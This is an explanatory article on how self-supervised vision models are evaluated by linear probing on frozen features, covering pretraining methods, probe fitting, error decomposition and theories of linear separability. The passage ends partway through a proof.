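# Linear probing: how self-supervised vision models are evaluated with a frozen backbone and a linear classifier

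## Self-supervised pretraining and the frozen-feature test

Linear probing measures how well a vision model represents images. An evaluator freezes the weights of a trained network, trains one linear classifier on the vectors the network outputs, and reports the classifier's accuracy on images outside its training set. Researchers use it mainly for self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels and so have no classification accuracy to report after training.

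An ordinary supervised classifier trains on images paired with labels. Its last layer outputs one score per class, so its accuracy can be measured directly by counting how often the highest score falls on the correct label. Self-supervised learning drops the human labels and makes its targets from the images themselves. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* describes this as creating surrogate labels from an unlabelled dataset. The resulting exercise, usually called a pretext task, might be to match two crops of the same photograph or fill in a blanked-out region. The answers aren't useful in themselves, but researchers hope that a network cannot do the task well without learning regularities about objects and scenes that also help with tasks people care about.

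Given a photograph of a dog, such a network outputs a list of, say, 768 or 2,048 numbers. No single number stands for "dog", and no rule marks one list as right and another as wrong, so the model's accuracy can't be measured until somebody adds a component that turns the numbers into class names. Somebody also has to choose which task to test. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, point out that nobody can test a pretrained model on every task it might later be used for, so the field relies on a few proxies, most of them classification.

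### Two families of training task

The backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into numbers, which are called its features or representation. During training, it has temporary components attached, which vary with the pretext task. Most self-supervised methods for images belong to one of two families.

Joint-embedding methods train the backbone to give similar features to different views of one image. SimCLR, the Google Research method, is a clear example. The training program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, resizing, colour shifts and blurring. The network turns each of the 2N copies into a vector z. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

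$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. This amounts to a multiple-choice question: which of the other 2N − 1 copies came from the same photograph? The loss falls when partners move together and everything else moves apart.

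Other methods in the family learn without contrasting each image with other images. In BYOL, one network learns to predict the output of a second network that receives a different view of the same image. The second network's weights are a slow running average of the first's. This setup risks collapse, where both networks output the same vector for every image and the prediction becomes trivially correct. BYOL avoids collapse through differences between its two halves, including a small extra network, the predictor, on one side only. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) cites a test on SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL, in which removing the predictor left accuracy below 1% on ImageNet, the standard image collection described later.

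Masked image modelling hides part of an image and trains the network to predict it from the rest. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a simple version, called MAE, in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and removes three quarters of them at random. The backbone processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded patches plus a placeholder for each of the 147 missing ones, and outputs pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error over the missing patches. MAE hides so much of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other, and a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. Linear probing accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as He and colleagues increased the hidden share to about three quarters.

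The families also differ in how much they depend on augmentation, the random alteration of images. In a joint-embedding method, the alterations determine what the features leave out. If two views of a photograph differ in colour and the loss is lower when their features match, the backbone can lower the loss by discarding colour. He and colleagues cite earlier results in which accuracy drops by 13% for BYOL and 28% for SimCLR when cropping is the only alteration. MAE's random masks already vary the task, and it still reaches 65.7% in linear probing with no augmentation.

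The families overlap. I-JEPA hides parts of an image but predicts their features instead of their pixels. DINOv2, a widely used set of models from Meta, combines a joint-embedding loss with a masked-prediction loss.

### Why the training loss does not rank models

Training losses can't be used to rank self-supervised methods, because each method's loss has a different scale. For example, a backbone that outputs the same vector for every image is useless, but its loss depends on the method. Under SimCLR, all the similarities are equal, so the loss is ln(2N − 1) for a batch of N photographs. That is about 6.2 for a batch of 256 and 9.0 for a batch of 4,096, so SimCLR losses can't be compared even across batch sizes. BYOL's loss is the squared distance between two vectors of length one, and for the same backbone it can be zero, the best possible value. In the variant of MAE that rescales the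 pixels of each patch to a variance of one, a network with no information about the missing patches would have an error of about 1.

Even within a single method, a lower training loss can accompany worse features. Kaiming He and colleagues trained one MAE that hid patches at random and another that kept one of every four patches visible in a regular grid. The grid made the task easier because a missing patch always had a visible one close by, and that model had the lower training loss and sharper reconstructions. But its features were worse, reaching 66.0% in linear probing against 73.5% for the model trained with random masking.

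Some recent work tries to fix this. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) says that in the latest joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs, which include I-JEPA), the loss correlates poorly with later performance and may not fall steadily. Its method adds a loss term that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, which prevents collapse. Across many training settings, the method's loss has a rank correlation of about 85% with linear probing accuracy, and nearly 99% after correcting for the weight that balances the two terms of the loss. *VISReg* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.996 between loss and accuracy over one 100-epoch training run.

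The *VISReg* figure is less impressive than it looks, because loss mostly falls and accuracy mostly rises during a healthy training run, so the two would correlate strongly almost regardless of how they are related. The LeJEPA result is stronger evidence because it compares separate runs with different settings. If it holds up, developers could choose among LeJEPA runs without labels. It would not help them compare a LeJEPA model with an MAE model, because MAE's loss measures something else.

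Statistics computed from the features are available for any backbone, but they don't fully solve the problem. In *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, Xu and Lowe (2024) grouped features into clusters and scored the clusters without using labels. The scores tracked linear probing accuracy for SimCLR and MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, but not for the other methods they tried. RankMe, a measure of how many independent directions the features spread over, works well for choosing settings within one method. Balestriero and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods, and note that a matrix of random numbers also has full rank. All these studies still check their label-free measure against accuracy on labelled images.

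### The head that training throws away

Most joint-embedding methods add a projection head, or projector, after the backbone, usually consisting of two or three fully connected layers. They compute the loss on the head's output rather than directly on the backbone's features. After training, the developers discard the head and keep the backbone.

Adding a head and then discarding it helps a lot, even though training shapes the discarded layers most directly. According to Balestriero and colleagues, adding a head in a 100-epoch training run raises ImageNet accuracy from around 50% to 68% for SimCLR and from 48% to 68% for VICReg, another joint-embedding method. This is probably because the last layers of any network specialise in the training task, and the features will be used for something other than matching crops. With a head, the layers that specialise are the ones discarded. Balestriero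 and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bordes and co-workers that fits this explanation. The researchers used class labels to decide which images should match, which made the training task nearly the same as the test. The best features for ImageNet were then at the end of the head and no longer in the backbone.

MAE's decoder plays a similar role, and He et al. discard it too. Linear probing accuracy rises from 65.5% with a one-block decoder to 73.5% with eight blocks. They suggest that a shallow decoder leaves some of the pixel reconstruction to the backbone's last layers, which then hold less of the information needed for recognition.

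### What the backbone outputs

Two kinds of backbone dominate this literature, and they deliver their features in different forms.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. It also has shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. The usual size is ResNet-50, whose last block turns a standard 224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network then averages over the grid to produce one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image.

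A vision transformer (ViT) outputs a set of vectors. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and add information about its position. They add one more vector to this sequence, the CLS (class) token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The transformer's attention layers then mix information among all the vectors. An image of H by W pixels has HW/P² square patches P pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens and one CLS token. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers in ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge.

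A linear classifier for whole images needs a single vector. A ResNet provides an obvious one, but with a transformer the evaluator has to choose, usually between the CLS token, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues use as the image representation, and the average of the patch tokens. Balestriero and colleagues say that using the average instead makes little difference to accuracy when the training method does not need a CLS token.

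### ImageNet-1k and top-1 accuracy

The labelled images nearly always come from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The classes include many dog breeds as well as vehicles, tools and household objects.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the labelled class the highest score. Some papers also report top-5 accuracy, the share for which the labelled class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would get 0.1% top-1 accuracy, and one percentage point corresponds to 500 validation images. Image preparation is fairly standard. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), for instance, resizes each validation image to 256 pixels and crops out the central 224-pixel square.

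Pretraining and linear probing often use the same training images. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrain MAE on the ImageNet-1k training set without labels, then train the classifier on the same images with labels. The backbone has therefore already processed every image the classifier learns from, but none of the validation images. Some larger models use other pretraining data, such as the 142 million images collected for DINOv2.

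### Freeze, fit, measure

Researchers remove the head or decoder from the pretrained backbone and freeze the backbone's weights. They run the labelled training images through it and fit a linear classifier that maps each feature vector to 1,000 class scores. They then run the validation images through the backbone and classifier and report top-1 accuracy. Each class score is just a weighted sum of the features. For ViT-Base, the classifier has about 769,000 trainable parameters, compared with 86 million in the backbone. Researchers credit the accuracy to the backbone because such a simple classifier can distinguish the classes only if the backbone's features already largely separate them.

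A readout is any procedure that turns features into predictions, and three are common in evaluations of self-supervised models. k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classification trains nothing and labels an image by a vote among the k training images whose features are closest to its own. Linear probing trains a single linear layer on top of the frozen backbone. Fine-tuning adds a similar layer and trains it together with the backbone, so it measures how good a starting point the pretrained weights are.

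The choice of evaluation method affects the score a paper reports. On the same validation images, the ViT-Large that He and colleagues pretrained with MAE scores 73.5% in linear probing and 84.9% after fine-tuning.

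## How linear probing accuracy is defined and computed

To compute a linear probing score such as MAE's 73.5%, the evaluator trains only the linear probe and keeps the backbone frozen. The backbone outputs d features, written f(x), for an image x. For K classes, the probe consists of a K-by-d weight matrix W and a list b of K offsets. The calculation has five steps.

1. Run the labelled training images through the backbone to get f(x) for each.
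2. Compute a score for every class: s = Wf(x) + b.
3. Convert the scores to probabilities and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the labelled class has a low probability.
4. Adjust W and b, and nothing else, to minimise the average loss.
5. Run the held-out images through the backbone and the fitted probe, predict the highest-scoring class for each, and report top-1 accuracy.

For n training images with labels y₁ to yₙ, the probabilities and the loss are

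$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad L(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The formula on the left is the softmax function. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss for that image is then 0.41 if the label is the highest-scoring class and 2.41 if it is the lowest-scoring class. A probe whose weights are all zero gives each ImageNet class a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

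This model is also called multinomial logistic regression. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used it to measure the features at every layer of a network. They compared their probes to thermometers, and they prevented the probes from changing the network's weights so that measuring the features would not alter them.

The probe has Kd + K parameters. That is 769,000 for ViT-Base (768,000 weights and 1,000 offsets) and 2,049,000 for a ResNet-50, about 2.7 times as many. The classifier may therefore contribute quite different amounts to the scores of two backbones, even when those scores are equal.

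Some papers omit the offsets. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), for example, defines the probe's output as Wz, where z is the feature vector. Others report a different measure of accuracy. *IConE* (2026), which tests a self-supervised method on medical images, uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some of its classes are much larger than others. Balanced and ordinary accuracy are equal on ImageNet-1k because its validation set has 50 images of every class.

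### Why the fit is a convex problem

Step 4 minimises cross-entropy because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. A tiny change in W usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the slope of the error rate is usually zero and gives an optimiser no direction in which to adjust W. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with W. For a linear probe it is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface.

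To see why, write the loss for one image with label y as

$$\ell = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k) - s_y$$

The log of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the scores, and subtracting s_y, a linear term, keeps it convex. The scores are linear in W and b because the features are fixed, so the loss on each example is also convex in W and b. Averaging over examples preserves convexity, so any local minimum of the loss is a global one. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because the features then depend on the backbone's weights through many nonlinear layers.

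Alain and Bengio point out that when a problem has a single lowest value, one can discuss that value without worrying about how an optimiser reached it. The minimum loss is a property of the features and labels, and doesn't depend on where the optimiser starts.

Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores for an image by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many different probes can share the minimum loss. If the probe can classify every training image correctly, the loss has no minimum, because doubling all the weights makes each correct prediction more confident and brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, removes both problems. *IConE* uses this penalty and fits the probe with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates the curvature of the loss, for at most 1,000 iterations.

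Many evaluations instead use stochastic gradient descent, which updates W and b after each small batch of images, and stop after a fixed number of passes through the data. The result then depends somewhat on chance. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trained five probes on each backbone to average out differences in starting weights, batch order and optimiser noise. It also pretrained four copies of each backbone, which gave 20 probing runs per setting, but computed confidence intervals from the four backbone averages. This is the right method because five probes on one backbone give little information about how much the score would change if the backbone were pretrained again, and counting all 20 runs as independent would overstate the precision. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) also reports an average over five runs.

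### The best linear classifier and the fitted one

Theoretical work on linear probing usually concerns an ideal quantity. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define the linear probe error of a backbone f as

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \min_{B} \Pr_{x}\left[\, y(x) \neq g_{f,B}(x) \,\right]$$

Here x is an image drawn at random from the population of natural images, y(x) is its true class, and g is the prediction of a linear classifier with weights B. Because the minimum is over every possible B, this is the error rate of the best linear classifier for these features, whether or not anyone could find it from a finite set of labels. Their theorem bounds this error rate under assumptions about how images of one class relate to each other.

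Unlike the usual probe, their classifier has no bias terms and predicts an image's class by a vote over random augmentations of the image. The standard practice is to classify a single central crop.

Three things push measured accuracy below the best a linear classifier could achieve on the whole population of images. The probe is trained on a sample of about 1.28 million labelled images, so it partly fits accidents of that sample. The optimiser may stop before it reaches the minimum cross-entropy. Even at that minimum, the classifier may not be the one that makes the fewest errors. Measuring accuracy on 50,000 validation images then adds a little sampling noise in either direction. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 points between two models on a leaderboard could easily be noise.

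The ideal accuracy cannot be observed, but two measurable accuracies roughly bracket it. Accuracy on held-out images tends to underestimate it, and accuracy on the probe's own training images tends to overestimate it, because W and b were fitted to those images. For some models, the gap between the two is very wide.

### Four clusters that no straight line separates

To see what the ideal quantity measures, suppose a backbone has two features and the images fall into four tight clusters of equal size, centred on (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An image belongs to class A if the product of its two features is positive and class B if negative, so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square.

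No straight line separates the classes. A linear classifier predicts A when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If it classifies both A corners correctly, then w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b are both positive, and adding them gives 2b > 0. Classifying both B corners correctly requires 2b < 0, by the same addition. The classifier must therefore get at least one corner wrong. A line that cuts off a single corner, such as x₁ + x₂ = 1, gets the other three right, so the best linear accuracy is 75%.

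Without the offset b, the accuracy would be only 50%, because the line would have to pass through the origin. It would then separate opposite corners, which have the same label.

The usual fitting procedure, which minimizes cross-entropy, does not find the 75% solution. When all the weights are zero, the four corners' contributions to the gradient of the cross-entropy cancel. Since the loss is convex, this point is the global minimum. The fitted probe gives every image a probability of one half for each class, which is no better than guessing. The 75% solution classifies more images correctly but has a higher cross-entropy. In a real sample, the clusters would be slightly unequal and the weights not quite zero, so which corners the probe got right would depend on chance.

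If the backbone also outputs a third feature, the product x₁x₂, the clusters move to (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The plane where the third feature equals zero now separates the classes, so linear accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The third feature adds no information, though, because it can be computed from the first two.

One-nearest-neighbour classification gets 100% in both cases, because the labelled image closest to a new one is in the same cluster and so has the same label. One labelled image per cluster is enough. Whether the original two features are "good" therefore depends on the classifier applied to them.

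Information and linear accuracy also differ in real networks. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a layer cannot contain more information about the class than the layer before it. They fitted probes along a ResNet-50 trained with labels on ImageNet. Probe error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, but it could not have fallen if probes measured information.

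Part of that fall in error may come from the size of the probe. Alain and Bengio averaged each layer's grid to one number per channel, and deeper layers have more channels, so their probes had more features. But the error also fell among layers of equal width, from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels and from 41% to 31% over the three with 2,048, so the classes are more linearly separable in the later layers.

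This can happen even when a network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the outputs of the network's random layers, with most of the improvement at the first nonlinear function. Random nonlinear features can make classes easier for a linear classifier to separate, as the product did in the four-cluster example. MNIST is an easy dataset, and random features would do far worse on ImageNet, but the result is a reason to compare a linear probing score with that of an untrained network as well as with chance.

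### Stretching and mixing the features

Suppose somebody multiplies every feature vector by an invertible matrix A, which may rotate, stretch and mix the features but never squashes two different vectors together. The best linear accuracy stays exactly the same. If W was the best set of weights for the old features z, then WA⁻¹ gives the same scores for the new ones:

$$(WA^{-1})(Az) + b = Wz + b$$

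The reverse also holds, so the two sets of features allow the same predictions. HaoChen and colleagues prove this for their definition. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same observation about the probe's minimum loss.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is not invariant in this way. In the two-feature version of the four clusters, with 100 labelled images scattered within 0.05 of each centre, dividing the first feature by a million leaves the centres that were at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) only two millionths of a unit apart. The nearest labelled image to a new one then depends almost entirely on small differences in the second feature, and comes from the wrong cluster about half the time. Nearest-neighbour accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. The best linear classifier still gets 75%, with its first weight a million times larger. Using cosine similarity instead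 of distance, which is also common for nearest neighbours, does not restore the invariance. Only restricted maps, such as rotations and reflections, are sure to preserve both distances and angles.

Whether this invariance is desirable seems to depend on the purpose. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* treats it as desirable in a statistic that should predict performance on new tasks, because the linear probe used to measure that performance has it too. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against it for comparing the representations of two networks. They found that networks trained from different random starting points agree on which directions in feature space vary most, and they argue that a measure that ignores scale discards this information. If the features are used only to train a linear layer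 on plenty of labels, their scale hardly matters. It matters a great deal for retrieving images by distance, and the ideal linear accuracy will not reveal a problem there.

However, this invariance holds only for the best possible classifier, and the measured score can still change. As Kornblith and colleagues explain, gradient descent fits the directions of largest variation first, so if training stops early, the result depends on how the features are scaled. In the example above, a feature a million times smaller produces a gradient a million times smaller and needs a weight a million times larger, so learning to use it would take about a trillion times as many steps at the same learning rate. An L2 penalty has a similar effect because it penalizes large weights. *IConE* rescales each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one before fitting, which would undo the stretch in this example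 but not a map that also mixes features.

### Splitting the error into four parts

Low accuracy can come from classes that are hard to separate linearly in the backbone's features, or from a probe that had too few labels to find a good boundary. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) divides the error into four components to distinguish these causes.

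- **Approximation error** is what would remain with the best possible weights for that type of backbone and a linear probe.
- **Representation usability error** is the extra error from learning the features by self-supervision. It is large when the features do not make the classes linearly separable.
- **Probe generalisation error** comes from training the probe on a finite number of labelled images.
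- **Encoder generalisation error** comes from pretraining the backbone, or encoder, on a finite number of images.

Estimating these directly would mean pretraining each backbone several times, which costs too much. Dubois and colleagues get by with one pretrained backbone, and change which images the probe trains on and which it has to classify. They measure four error rates, each from a harder test than the one before:

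1. E₁ is the training error of an ordinary supervised network with the same architecture.
2. E₂ is the probe's error on its own training images.
3. E₃ is the probe's error on 50,000 ImageNet training images withheld from the probe but not from the backbone's pretraining.
4. E₄ is the usual linear probing error, on validation images new to both backbone and probe.

The components are the differences between successive rates:

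$$E_4 = \underbrace{E_1}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(E_2 - E_1)}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(E_3 - E_2)}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{(E_4 - E_3)}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

A supervised ResNet-50 misclassifies 0.85% of its training images. A linear probe on a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a joint-embedding method, misclassifies 1.08% of its training images, 22.5% of the withheld images and 25.8% of the validation images. Its usability error is therefore 0.23 points (1.08 − 0.85), and its probe generalisation error is 21.4 points (22.5 − 1.08).

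Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 pretrained models, which covered 28 training objectives, 20 architectures and seven years of research. Only 14 of the models were their own. The table gives their results for five, in percentage points of ImageNet error. RotNet, an early method, trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. SwAV and MSN, which are newer, train a network to assign different views of an image to the same cluster. The last column gives the error of a probe trained on three labelled images per class.

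| Model | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total error | Error with 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet, ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 36.22 | 21.71 | 0.19 | 58.96 | 94 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 21.42 | 3.34 | 25.83 | 64 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 (4× width) | 0.00 | 0.24 | 19.85 | 3.67 | 23.76 | 63 |
| MSN, ViT-Large | 0.55 | 4.54 | 12.60 | 7.96 | 25.66 | 37 |
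| MAE, ViT-Large | 0.55 | 9.23 | 12.45 | 3.42 | 25.65 | 69 |

Usability error used to be the largest component, as it is for RotNet. It fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of contrastive methods, and probe generalisation error has been the largest since then. Approximation error is negligible throughout, and encoder generalisation error has stayed small. The small encoder generalisation error surprised Dubois and colleagues, because the backbone is far more complex than the probe and trains on the same images.

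Dubois and colleagues conclude that probe generalisation is now the bottleneck. The direction of this finding is probably right, but its size is doubtful. Their usability estimate uses the probe's training error in place of the error of the best linear classifier, and they acknowledge that training error is usually too low for this. Any underestimate of usability error inflates the estimate of probe generalisation error by the same amount. The DINO figures imply that unlimited labels would remove 21.4 points of probe generalisation error and raise accuracy from 74% to about 96%. The true ceiling is probably well below 96%, because the probe has two million parameters and probably fitted some quirks of its 1.28 million training images.

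The split also depends on the order of the steps, but Dubois and colleagues got similar results when they swapped the two generalisation errors. More restrictively, the method needs the probe's training images to be among those used for pretraining, so it cannot be used for probes on a new kind of image.

### Trading usability against generalisation

Two extreme backbones show why improving usability might worsen probe generalisation. If a backbone outputs the same vector for every image, a probe cannot overfit, and it does equally badly on training images and new ones. If a backbone gives each training image its own feature, a probe can label all of them perfectly but learn nothing about any other image. Good backbones lie between these extremes, but Dubois and colleagues found that among the best models of each year, lower usability error tended to come with higher probe generalisation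 error.

The number of features is one cause. Extra features cannot make the best possible linear classifier worse, because it can give them zero weight, and a useful one can make it much better, as the product did in the four-cluster example. But they also give a trained probe more ways to fit chance patterns in the training labels. The wide SwAV network outputs 8,192 features, more than the 3,000 images in a training set with three images per class, so a linear probe on those features can in general fit any labels, including random ones. In comparisons between models that differed only in the number of features, each unit increase in the logarithm of that number was associated with a 3.9-point fall in usability error and a 3.8-point rise in probe generalisation error. When the probe is trained with all the labels, these two changes nearly cancel.

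Using more features can lower accuracy when there are few labels. Dubois and colleagues compared two sets of features from the same frozen ViT-Small, pretrained with the MUGS method. The CLS token of the last block gives 384 features, and joining the CLS tokens of the last four blocks gives 1,536. With all of ImageNet's labels, the longer vector was slightly more accurate, at 77.3% against 77.0%. With three labels per class, its accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 57.9% for the shorter one.

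The same pattern appears between models. SwAV's wide ResNet scores 76% against 74% for MSN's ViT-Large with all the labels, but 37% against 63% with three labels per class. Dubois and colleagues sorted the leading models into five categories by architecture and pretraining data, and no category had the same model in first place in both settings. A ranking by ordinary linear probing accuracy is therefore a poor guide for someone with only a few labelled images.

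The four components are not a complete guide either. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its components and n, the number of labelled images:

$$E(n) \approx E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{enc}} + 0.49\,E_{\text{use}} + (0.51\,E_{\text{use}} + E_{\text{probe}})\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{0.15}$$

where N is the size of the full training set. It does well overall, explaining about 94% of the variance in settings left out of the fit. But consider the MSN and MAE rows of the table, which have the same architecture, almost the same total error and almost the same probe generalisation error. For three labels per class, the formula gives errors of about 48% for MSN and 51% for MAE. The measured errors are 37% and 69%. Something about how the two methods arrange their features matters a great deal when labels are scarce, and the decomposition largely misses it.

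The trade-off between usability and probe generalisation does not always hold. Vision transformers had lower probe generalisation error than ResNets with no loss of usability. Larger projection heads and more crops of each image during pretraining improved usability, and often probe generalisation as well. These are patterns among published models that differ in many ways, and Dubois and colleagues caution against reading them as cause and effect.

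## Why good representations are expected to separate classes linearly

Linear probing assumes that a good representation puts different semantic classes on different sides of flat boundaries in feature space. A representation can be good without doing this. In the four-cluster example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled every image correctly from features on which no linear classifier could exceed 75% accuracy. The assumption therefore needs justification, and two arguments for it are common.

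One reason to use a linear classifier is that it is too weak to learn to recognise objects itself, so a high score has to come mostly from the features. A large neural network used as the readout could reach high accuracy even from raw pixels. This is a good reason to use a weak readout, but it doesn't explain why the readout should be linear.

Another argument for linear separability is practical. People pretrain a backbone once and then apply it to many tasks, often with few labels and little computing power. Features that a small classifier can use directly are more useful to them than features that need another large network to interpret. This argument depends on how people use the backbone, and someone who plans to retrain all of it has less reason to need linearly separable features.

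### Information and usable information

One objection is that linear separability measures how accessible information is in the features, not how much of it they contain. Alain and Bengio's probes of a ResNet-50 already showed this difference.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a reply. They define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. For features X and labels Y, they define

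$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label y given x, and ∅ means that f receives no input. The V-information, I_V, is how much access to the features lowers the best achievable log loss. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

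If V is the set of linear softmax classifiers, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that a linear probe could reach on the whole population of images. With 1,000 equally common classes, the loss without features is about 6.9 nats, so a backbone whose best probe has a loss of 1.0 provides about 5.9 nats of linearly usable information.

Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For any realistic reader, though, the decrypted text is far more useful. A backbone similarly makes the information in pixels easier for a linear classifier to use. In the four-cluster example, the original two features held one bit of Shannon information about the class, none of it linearly usable. Adding their product as a third feature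 raised the linearly usable amount to one bit.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose estimates are notoriously poor for variables with many dimensions. For a simple enough V with bounded log-probabilities, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples.

The objection is correct, but it does little to undermine linear probing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also distinguishes total from usable information, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding of a label can have much of the former and little of the latter. Linear probing measures the information that a linear classifier can use, which is well defined and arguably more relevant than total information, since the raw pixels already maximise the total.

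However, the theory works equally well for any choice of V, such as linear classifiers or two-layer networks, and that choice can change how two backbones rank. With linear classifiers, a backbone that outputs the original two features of the four-cluster example would lose to one on which a linear classifier reaches 80% accuracy and no other classifier does better. The first backbone would win easily if V included products of features. The case for linear classifiers has to come from the two practical arguments above.

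### When any labelling is separable

Linear separability can also be too easy to achieve. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing n points into two classes a flat boundary can produce. For points with d features and a boundary through the origin, the number is

$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{i}$$

The points must be in general position, meaning roughly that no small group of them happens to lie in a lower-dimensional flat space. An offset acts like one extra feature, so for four points in a plane, a line with an offset can separate 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as in the four-cluster example.

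If there are no more points than features, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. For example, if a backbone produces 4,096 features, a linear classifier can fit all 2⁵⁰⁰ labellings of 500 images, including random ones, provided that the feature vectors are in general position. This is true even if the backbone is untrained. A 224×224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, so a linear classifier on raw pixels could fit any labelling of 150,000 images in general position.

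In such cases, separating the training images is therefore not evidence of a good representation. If the labels were assigned by coin flip, the classifier would still get 100% on those 500 images, but about 50% on new ones. Only held-out accuracy can show whether the backbone's features separate the classes or the probe has just memorised the labels.

The share of separable labellings falls quickly as images are added. It is exactly one half when there are twice as many images as features (n = 2d). For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, it is below one in 2^1,000,000. If a probe could separate all the animals in ImageNet from everything else, that would be evidence of real structure in the features, even on the probe's own training images. Held-out accuracy is still what matters to users, and unlike Cover's count, it also measures partial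 success.

### Pairs from one hidden class

None of this explains why a backbone trained without labels would separate classes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) proved one of the first guarantees of such separation for contrastive methods, the family that includes SimCLR.

They assume that the world contains hidden, or latent, classes. To make a training example, nature picks a class at random and draws two images, x and x⁺, independently from it. It then picks another class at random and draws a third image, x⁻. The training loss is

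$$L_{\text{con}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x)^\top \left(f(x^+) - f(x^-)\right)\right)\right], \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v})$$

The loss is low when x has a larger inner product with its partner than with the third image. Let p be the probability that the two randomly chosen classes are the same. The central inequality is then

$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \leq \frac{L_{\text{con}}(f) - p}{1 - p}$$

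where L_sup is the loss of a linear classifier on a task with two of the latent classes, averaged over such tasks. The proof is short:

1. Hold x fixed, and replace f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) by the average features of their classes, μ⁺ and μ⁻.
2. Because ℓ is convex, the loss at an average is never more than the average loss (Jensen's inequality), so this replacement cannot raise the loss.
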